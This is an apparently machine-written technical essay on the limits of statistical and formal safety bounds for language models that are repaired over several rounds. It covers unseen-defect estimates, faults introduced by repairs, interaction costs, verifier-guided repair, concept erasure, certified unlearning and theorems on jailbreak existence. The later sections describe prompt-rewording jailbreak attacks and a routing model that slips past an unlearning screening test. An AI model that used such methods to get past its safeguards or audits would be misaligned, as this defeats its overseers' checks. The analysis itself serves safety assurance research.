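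This is true in the masking example, since 5% is less than 10%. But s/n leaves out the door's 10%, because it counts only defects with a single report. If 1,000 people try the model, about 100 report the absurd first dose. If there are no other defects, the estimate is therefore zero, which is correct for the version people tried, since nobody can reach the double dose in it. After 100 reports, however, the developers will certainly repair the first dose, and the repaired version harms 5% of its users.

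The claim therefore holds for the build as tested but can fail after developers repair a frequently reported defect. The door argument does support a weaker bound. If the repairs work and create no new faults, the repaired version's failure rate is at most the unseen mass plus the rates of all the repaired defects. In the example this comes to 10%, the same as before the repair.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make no claim about how one estimate relates to the next. Their reading of the mathematics is sound, but it is narrower than the promise that hidden defects need no attention.

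They also recommend recomputing s/n on the enlarged sample as more reports arrive. This works well for an unchanged program, but after a repair the old reports can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the 5% consists of 50 separate defects that each affect one user in 1,000. Among 100 users of the repaired version, about 4.5 of these defects appear exactly once, so the estimate is 4.5%, close to the true unseen mass. If the developers add the 1,000 earlier users, who could not have met any of the 50 defects, the estimate drops to 0.4%.

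### Faults created by repairs

Some new failures were not hidden anywhere before the repair. A repair can create them. If each repair creates m new faults on average, N original faults lead to mN new ones, whose repairs create another m²N, and so on. For m below 1, the total is

N + mN + m²N + … = N/(1 − m)

With 1,000 original faults, the developers eventually face about 1,250 in total if m is 0.2 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. The total is very sensitive to m near 1, and an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20,000. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit.

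*A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023) describes the corresponding version of the Goel-Okumoto growth curve. The failure rate also declines more slowly, at 1 − m times the original exponential rate, so if m is 0.5, testers find twice as many faults in the long run and the failure rate falls half as fast. When the researchers fitted a more elaborate curve to a record of 128 errors, they set m to 0.2 for the early part of testing and 0.5 for the later part instead of estimating it from the data.

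It isn't enough to put N/(1 − m) in place of N in the N/(eT) bound, because the new faults have had less testing than the old ones. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a fault created by a repair after T_c queries contributes at most

1/(e(T − T_c))

to the expected failure rate after T queries. In other words, the clock restarts for that fault. After a million queries, each original fault contributes at most 0.37 in a million. A fault that a repair created 10,000 queries before the end can contribute 37 in a million. If the repair came only 100 queries before the end, the figure is about 3,700 in a million, ten times the bound for all 1,000 original faults together. For a fault created by the very last repair, the formula gives no limit at all.

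Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the difference shrinks once the total testing time is much longer than it was at the time of the repair. That is reassuring for a program that developers seldom change, but it doesn't help much if they retrain the medical model after every round and release it soon after the last round.

### How often repairs go wrong

In ordinary software, faulty repairs are common, though m is probably well below 1. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes that developers made to large operating systems after release. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. If every incorrect fix created exactly one new fault, m would be between 0.148 and 0.244, and the total number of faults would rise by 17%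 to 32%.

However, many bad fixes leave the original problem unsolved without creating a new one. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) studied 25,113 security vulnerabilities with open-source patches, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. In 641 cases an earlier fix was incomplete, and in 119 a fix introduced a new bug. One incomplete fix in Linux rejected numbers above a maximum, but the program could read a very large number as negative and let it through. The complete fix came 18 days later. The 119 cases are only 0.5% of all the vulnerabilities, but this is probably an undercount because a new bug is counted only if the database links its repair to the original vulnerability.

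Developers of the Firefox browser keep unusually good records of which change caused which bug. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) reports that 12.2% of 97,347 changes between 2019 and 2025 introduced at least one known bug. The changes include new features as well as repairs, and the percentage leaves out bugs that nobody found or traced. One repair restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page, after which the search box moved whenever a search had no results. A tester checking the scrollbar would have had little reason to search for something that wasn't there.

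AI coding agents have the same difficulty. In *TensorBench* (2026), the share of their changes that broke at least one existing test ranged from 16.1% for Claude 4.7 to 36.7% for Codex 5.4. Codex 5.4 did worse on this measure than the versions before and after it, although each new version solved more of the tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested repairs that require changes in several places. Two of the four agents left the programs with more failing tests than before, by an average of 1.50 and 2.10 tests. One new fault can break several tests, so these increases do not show that m was above 1.

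A chain of removal rounds most resembles the experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), in which agents handled a series of requests on the same code. For every model, chains most often first failed because the agent did what the request asked but broke something else. Protected tests failed in 1,251 such cases across the study, and in 1,111 of these (89%) the failed tests included some for things the agent itself had built for an earlier request. The requests came in separate conversations, and the agent never saw those tests. A removal round can also easily undo earlier corrections if its developers check only the newest one.

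The value of m may also change as the work goes on. In *SWE-CI* (2026), agents maintained programs over many rounds, and the share of rounds that broke something rose over time for 12 of 20 models. The paper suggests that the agents do the easy work first and then resort to trial and error. This is weak evidence for a general trend, but if m does rise, an estimate of N/(1 − m) based on early rounds will be too low.

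Challet and Le Du (2003), in *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, asked whether a program can become free of faults at all if repairs also break things. In their model, a program has many parts, each with M pieces. When a user reports a part, a programmer goes through all its pieces, fixes each faulty one with probability φ and breaks each working one with probability β. If programmers keep revising the part, the average number of faulty pieces settles at

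βM/(φ + β)

The paper prints the denominator as 1 + β − φ, apparently because the derivation treats φ as the chance that a fault survives. With 20 pieces, φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, about two pieces are faulty at any time. But each revision has a 12% chance of leaving all 20 pieces working, after which users stop complaining and programmers leave the part alone. With 200 pieces, that chance is less than one in a billion.

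Developers of a language model can't leave the finished parts alone in this way if each round of fine-tuning may change any of the weights. Challet and Le Du also find that software does not stay free of faults if users report imaginary faults and programmers act on them without checking. False alarms from the judge could have the same effect in removal rounds.

None of these rates applies directly to fine-tuning. Developers would have to agree on what counts as one fault before they could measure m for a language model.

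### A billion combinations

Developers might try to save the sum by measuring the interactions and adding them as corrections. For two removals A and B, the interaction is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

where f is the failure rate of the model with those removals. For the two redundant safeguards it is 0.1% − 0 − 0 + 0, or 0.1%. With more removals, the exact failure rate is the original rate plus all the separate effects, plus an interaction for every pair, plus a further one for every triple, and so on up to the full set. Adding separate effects leaves out everything from the pairs onward.

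Thirty removals form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) subsets of all sizes. If a test that supports a bound of one in a million costs $30,000, testing every pair costs about $13 million and testing every triple another $122 million. Testing all the subsets would cost about $32 trillion, not counting the cost of training the models. If the order of the removals also matters, the full set alone has about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders.

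Most of the subsets probably have no noticeable interaction of their own, but there are so many subsets that even tiny interactions can add up. If each triple raised the failure rate by one in ten million, the 4,060 triples together would raise it by about 406 in a million. To keep their total below one in a million, the average triple would have to contribute less than one in four billion, which is far too little to measure. A developer who wants to ignore the higher interactions therefore needs a reason to believe that nearly all of them are exactly zero.

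### What restores a bound

The developers can avoid this problem by running one new test on the final model. A test on three million queries costs $30,000 and measures the combined effect of all 30 removals.

Repeating the 30 separate tests on the final model would also make the sum valid, but it would use queries inefficiently. For all 30 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each clean test of n queries gives a bound of about 6.4/n, so the sum is 192/n. If the judge instead checks for all 30 types in one test of n queries, a clean result gives a combined bound of 3/n. The separate tests therefore use 30 times as many queries and give a bound 64 times as loose.

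Proof that the removals act on separate parts can preserve the older results. Suppose a fixed program sends all dosing questions, 3% of the total, to one model and everything else to another. If the first model has an upper bound of 100 in a million and the second has one of one in a million, the whole system has a bound of

0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 1 ≈ 4 in a million

provided both bounds hold together at the stated confidence. The developers can now retrain the dosing model and test only that one again, because the other model's answers have not changed. Inside a single network, such separation is much harder to prove. The orthogonal projections of Belieni and colleagues come close, but only for the texts whose directions they store.

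Separate weights are not quite enough, because masking can occur even if no other answer changes. If a better first answer leads more patients to ask a follow-up question, the second model receives a different mix of queries and its old bound may no longer apply. The proof must therefore cover both the answers and the mix of queries. Challet and Le Du assume in their model that a fault in one part does not affect the others, but acknowledge that this is clearly untrue of real programs.

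Evidence that large interactions are rare would help developers who want to offer many versions of a model. For example, they might distribute the 30 corrections as patches that each hospital can switch on or off, which allows about a billion versions. Research on combinatorial testing addresses a similar problem for the inputs of ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. For instance, if a microwave oven fails only at high power and a time of 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions.

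If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions is as good as testing everything. This takes relatively few tests because each one covers many combinations. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible states and 48 million combinations of four values. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests can cover all the four-value combinations. For 30 patches that can each be on or off, eight well-chosen versions cover every on-off combination of every pair.

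Pairs do not seem to be enough, though. In the 109 of 342 medical device recalls that had enough information to tell, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the reported flaws. For an early web browser and server, one or two conditions explained just over 70% of failures. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing pairs caught only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a range of 50% to 97% across studies.

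The failures that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed involved up to six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute, therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older summary, Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Covering every combination of six of the 30 patches would take at least 64 versions of the model, and in practice several times as many. Each version would need its own three million queries for a bound of one in a million, because a language model's failures are partly random and one answer would reveal little.

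The limit of six also comes from studying input conditions in ordinary programs, not changes to a neural network's weights. To use the same argument, developers would need a record of how many removals had to combine to cause each new failure in similar models. Experiments that only apply removals in one fixed order cannot provide that record, because they never test the later removals without the earlier ones. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, which includes any model that holds long conversations.

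## Can a limit be proved for every input?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, including wordings that attackers have not yet invented. Researchers have found such proofs for some repaired networks, for concepts erased from a model's internal signals, and for the deletion of training data. Most apply to models much simpler than a language model, and several limit something other than the rate of unsafe answers.

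### Repair with a verifier

Counterexample-guided repair is a strict form of the removal loop. It needs a specification, which is a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. For a small hypothetical network that calculates a painkiller dose from a child's body weight, the specification might be that the dose is at most 150 milligrams for every weight from 10 to 12 kilograms. A counterexample is an input whose output breaks the specification, such as 11.3 kilograms if the network gives 400 milligrams for that weight.

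The method also needs a verifier, a program that always finds a counterexample if one exists. A falsifier searches faster but can miss counterexamples. The tests and attacks in earlier sections are all falsifiers.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the loop as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
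2. Choose the network's weights so that it does its normal task as well as possible while meeting the specification for every input on the list.
3. Use the verifier to find the input that breaks the specification most badly.
4. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

If the loop stops, the network meets the specification for every input in the set. Boetius and colleagues ask whether it has to stop.

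For a linear model, the loop always ends. If the dose is a straight-line function of body weight, the highest dose between 10 and 12 kilograms occurs at one of the two ends. The verifier can therefore return only 10 or 12, and the loop ends after at most two repairs. With more inputs, the worst case is always at a corner of the allowed region. Twenty inputs, each with a lower and an upper limit, have about a million corners, which is still a finite number. The same argument works for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

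The repair loop can run forever if the input set is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues construct a small ReLU network in which the counterexamples and the weights keep growing with each repair.

Repeated repair can also run forever if the verifier returns any counterexample instead of the worst one. In their example, a model with a single weight θ outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. θ starts at 0 and has to reach 1. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and repairing it solves the problem in one step. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest case. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure rate falls from 100% to 83%, 75% and 70%, but never below 50%, however many rounds are run. Random testing would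 soon produce a larger x, so the example is mainly a warning for testers who keep searching in the same place.

In experiments with image and aircraft-control networks, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample usually led to faster repairs than verifiers that searched for the worst one. Using a falsifier was even faster, by about ten times on an image network. But the verifier often found more counterexamples after the falsifier had stopped finding any, and the network then needed several more repairs.

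Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the repair loop always ends for an ordinary network with a bounded set of inputs, the case that matters most in practice. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of ending.

Even a single verification can be too slow. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists several properties of ReLU networks that are co-NP-complete to check, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Repair is probably harder, since it requires finding one set of weights that works for all inputs. Wurm also proves that verification becomes hard when the weights can vary within narrow limits, even for networks that are simple enough to verify easily when the weights are fixed. A bound that still holds after fine-tuning would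 require verification across such a range of weights.

### Why unsafe text is hard to specify

A maximum dose is easy to write as an inequality, but "no dangerous medical advice" is not. A 400-milligram dose of ibuprofen may suit one adult but harm another who has kidney disease and may have mentioned it six messages earlier. Developers could define an unsafe answer as one that a judge model flags, but a proof would then show only that the judge never flags an answer, and any failure it misses would remain. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the specification would also have to limit the probability of an unsafe answer instead of constraining a single output.

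Proofs for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, therefore cover narrower claims. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. It changes one layer near the output by solving an optimisation problem with a constraint for each text the model must now classify correctly and each text whose class must stay the same. In the paper's tests, the repaired models met all of these constraints.

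The guarantee extends to a small region around each corrected text. If the correct class leads the next one by a margin g, and L limits how fast that margin can change, the class stays the same within a distance of g/(2L). This distance is measured in the model's internal signals just before the repaired layer. A paraphrase may fall outside the region, and the proof does not help developers predict which paraphrases will. Fine-tuning the whole layer also corrected every text in the repair set, but it did worse on new attacks than any other method in the comparison.

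Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, present an algorithm that can prove that a fixed prompt determines a transformer's output, whatever text follows it, up to a set length. If that output is safe, this proves it safe for every such continuation without testing each one. They tested the algorithm on a single-layer transformer. The property is also undesirable for uses such as medical advice, where a model that ignores the patient's question is useless.

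Verification can still help with parts of a larger system. The developers of the medical model could verify a small dose calculator and use statistical tests for the rest of each answer.

### Erasing a concept

Let h be the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside a language model. A linear classifier detects a concept, such as whether a patient is a child, by computing a weighted sum of these numbers, w · h, and comparing it with a cut-off. Researchers can change h so that provably no linear classifier can detect the concept.

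Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this in rounds. As *Reason to Rote* (2025) explains, researchers first train a linear classifier to predict the concept and then remove the direction w that it uses. For a concept that is either present or absent, the new representation is

h′ = (I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw)) · h

where I is again the identity matrix. If the classifier uses only the first number in the list, this formula sets that number to zero and keeps the others. The researchers then train a new classifier on h′ and repeat the process until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. In *Reason to Rote*, this took at most three rounds.

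Unlike counterexample-guided repair, the INLP loop must end, because every round removes a direction and a list of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 independent directions. In the worst case, the loop removes all of them and leaves no information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) notes that INLP removes information besides the target concept.

The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how much there was to remove. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that this number can change when the same information is expressed in different coordinates, even though the smallest number of directions that must be removed stays the same.

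A later method, LEACE, replaces the loop with a single formula. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a version that fits a separate projection for each label. Without those labels, the projection is

P = I − Σ^(1/2) · UUᵀ · Σ^(−1/2)

Σ describes how the numbers in h vary together. Read from right to left, the second term rescales h so that it varies equally in all directions, keeps only the part along the directions U that carry the concept, and restores the original scale. Subtracting this part makes the average representation the same for texts with and without the concept. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept from the edited representations then does no better than one that ignores them. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average change to h.

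The proof covers only linear readers. Suppose h has two numbers, and the concept is present when both have the same sign. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do not. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which always shows whether the concept is present. Later layers of a language model are non-linear and could learn to do the same.

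*MANCE* (2026) lists methods that also target non-linear information, such as one that repeatedly trains a non-linear reader and adjusts the representation to make that reader fail. A better reader might still recover the information. Non-linear methods can also leave information that a linear reader can recover, so *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies LEACE first.

Later training can also undermine the guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* notes that further training can move the erased information into directions that a fixed projection does not cover, so its method recalculates the projection every five passes through the training data.

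Even perfectly erasing a concept would not bound unsafe answers, because the model can still behave unsafely without it. If the medical model's developers erased the information that a patient is a child, the model would probably make more dosing errors.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning limits how far a model can differ, after deletion, from one that never had the data. Let U be the unlearned model and A a model retrained without the data. Both are random, because training involves random choices. In the definition that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, the following must hold for every possible set S of models, and also with U and A exchanged:

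Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ S] + δ

S could be the set of all models whose risk exceeds the developers' threshold. If retraining has a 1% chance of producing such a model, then unlearning with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 has at most a 1.2% chance. With ε = 5, the limit is above 100%, so it is useless.

The certificate therefore transfers a bound from the retrained model, but someone has to establish that bound first. For example, retraining a model without an outdated dosing table does not make it safe if it can learn the same errors from other documents.

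Most certified methods also assume that the training loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested what happens with neural networks, which violate this assumption. They repeatedly trained an image network on data that included a random half of some candidate batches, unlearned that half, and guessed from the final model which half it was. Good guesses prove that ε is large, because they distinguish unlearned batches from batches that were never in the training data. For one method with a certificate for convex losses, ε was at least 142.5, which would allow the two probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 10⁶².

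Two methods whose proofs do cover such networks passed the audit. But for one of them, the audit gave a lower limit of about zero even when the permitted ε was 100,000, so a low result is weak evidence of thorough deletion. The researchers also ran an experiment on Shakespeare text, but only with uncertified methods.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Some guarantees must hold whatever weights the model starts from, including random ones. A method that reached good performance from random weights would be a way to train from scratch. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) therefore concludes that a method with this kind of guarantee cannot also guarantee good performance in less time than the fastest possible retraining.

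The certificate covers any input fixed in advance, because answering a query only processes the model further. It does not ensure that a particular unlearned model and a particular retrained model agree on inputs found by searching. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to deleted images could reveal traces of those images in an unlearned model. On a standard image collection, an unlearned model still recognised slightly altered versions of over 7% of the deleted images where a retrained model did not.

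They also prove that such disagreement is "inevitable", but the theorem is weaker evidence than the measured 7%. It assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, and the probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

### When requests depend on earlier models

Many certificates for repeated deletion assume that people choose what to delete without regard to the models already published. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) show that the guarantee can fail when those models influence people's choices. One of the methods they attack, SISA, splits the training data at random into parts and trains a separate model on each. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose part contains that record.

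Suppose 1,000 records are split into ten equal parts, and the model trained on the first part reveals something embarrassing about the people in it. All 100 ask for deletion, which empties that part and leaves the other nine unchanged. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining 900 records again, with about 90 in each part. SISA's result is therefore very different from retraining, although the two would match exactly if the requests had been independent of the models.

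Gupta and colleagues solve this by adding noise to whatever the provider publishes, so that the published output reveals little about the random choices made in training. The certificate then holds for requests that depend on earlier models, but its bounds are weaker. Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request, do not need this protection.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that a deleted record can remain exposed even when the model perfectly matches one retrained without it. If a published model identifies one person, members of that person's group may ask for deletion too. Someone who knows how the group tends to react can infer the first person's data from the missing records.

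Developers look at the latest model's failures to decide what to remove next, so removal rounds depend on earlier models. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) offers a certificate for a series of requests, but still assumes that the requests are independent of all released models. The certificate would not apply to removal rounds without a further argument.

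### How far the certificates reach for language models

In July 2026, Yang and Yeung wrote that existing guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models". These guarantees have been tested on much smaller models. For example, the largest model tested in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is ResNet-18, an image network about a hundredth the size of Llama-3.2-1B.

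Most practical unlearning methods for language models work mainly from the data to be forgotten. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), their results depend on the model's training history before the deletion. A method that matches a retrained model in one experiment may therefore not match it after a different training history.

Without a proof, researchers rely on measurement. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compares eleven methods for making language models forget on four criteria: how much the model forgets, how much ability it keeps, whether outsiders can detect what it has forgotten, and whether the provider can show evidence of the deletion. No method met all four. The evidence is the average fall in the log-probability of the deleted answers between the old and new models.

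Such evidence is still far from a certificate, as the proposed remedy shows. If the gap between the original model and the new one is too small, the remedy is to train the new model until the gap is large. When a user sends a query, the original model writes a draft, and the system rejects it if the gap suggests deleted content. This improves the scores, but the original model still runs behind the filter with all its knowledge.

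### What a finite set of queries cannot exclude

Suppose testers use a fixed list of a million queries and see only the answers. For any safe model, another could give the same answers to those queries but give a lethal dose in reply to some other query. The testers could not distinguish the two. Yang and Yeung make this argument about unlearning, and illustrate it with a model that sends every query containing a deleted name to an older model that never learned the facts, and all other queries to the model that still retains them. Their main screening test caught this arrangement in 35 of 45 runs and accepted it in the other ten.

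The argument depends on allowing every conceivable model. If developers knew that the dose was a straight-line function of body weight, two queries would determine it for all body weights. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their claim to testers who see only outputs and assume nothing about the model. They leave open what testers could establish by inspecting the weights, knowing how the developers trained the model, or choosing queries at random or in response to earlier answers. For a large neural network, the difficulty is finding an assumption that is both true and strong enough to help.

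### A theorem that predicts unsafe output

Other theorems go further and give a minimum chance that a model can be made to answer unsafely. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a harmful concept and the wording around it. An attacker may change only the wording. The attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the chance that a successful wording exists is at least

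1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the attacker's influence and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot break, compared with choosing the answer probabilities at random.

The result depends heavily on γ. If 1 − Φ(a) is one in a million, γ = 10 gives a minimum chance of 99.999%, but γ = 1,000,000 gives zero. γ could plausibly be very large. Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers and training always produces a model that gives one standard refusal at least half the probability. Such models occupy about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the space of possible distributions. If even 1% of them resist the attacker, γ is at least about 10²⁹⁹, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless 1 − Φ(a) is below about 10⁻²⁹⁹.

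The rest of the argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. This is easy to accept, since Angell and colleagues sampled five models repeatedly and got harmful answers from all of them. But an answer counts as possible even when its probability is far too low to matter in use.

The second assumption is that rewording can shift the answer probabilities a given distance towards harmful answers. Safety training tries to reduce this distance, which the theorem takes as given. The success of X-Teaming against retrained models suggests that attackers can often shift the probabilities this way, but how far they can do so must be measured. In Su and colleagues' own experiments, a change to the training method lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 42.0% to 37.0%.

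### The reply from a fixed population

Both negative results are about whether a bad input exists, and neither rules out the bound on average risk that He and colleagues recommend. If a random test finds no unsafe responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how common always-unsafe queries are, without a proof about any particular query.

The reply depends on the population staying fixed, but attackers can change it. He and his colleagues therefore treat conditions that do not react to the system, such as weather, separately from people who try to defeat its safeguards. For attackers, they propose assuming the worst case within reasonable limits.

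Suppose tests support a bound of one in a million for the medical model's ordinary patients. If attackers send at most one query in ten million, the bound for all queries rises to about 1.1 in a million, even if every attack succeeds. The developers have to enforce the limit on attackers' share of queries, for example by restricting accounts, which they cannot do once anyone can download the weights.
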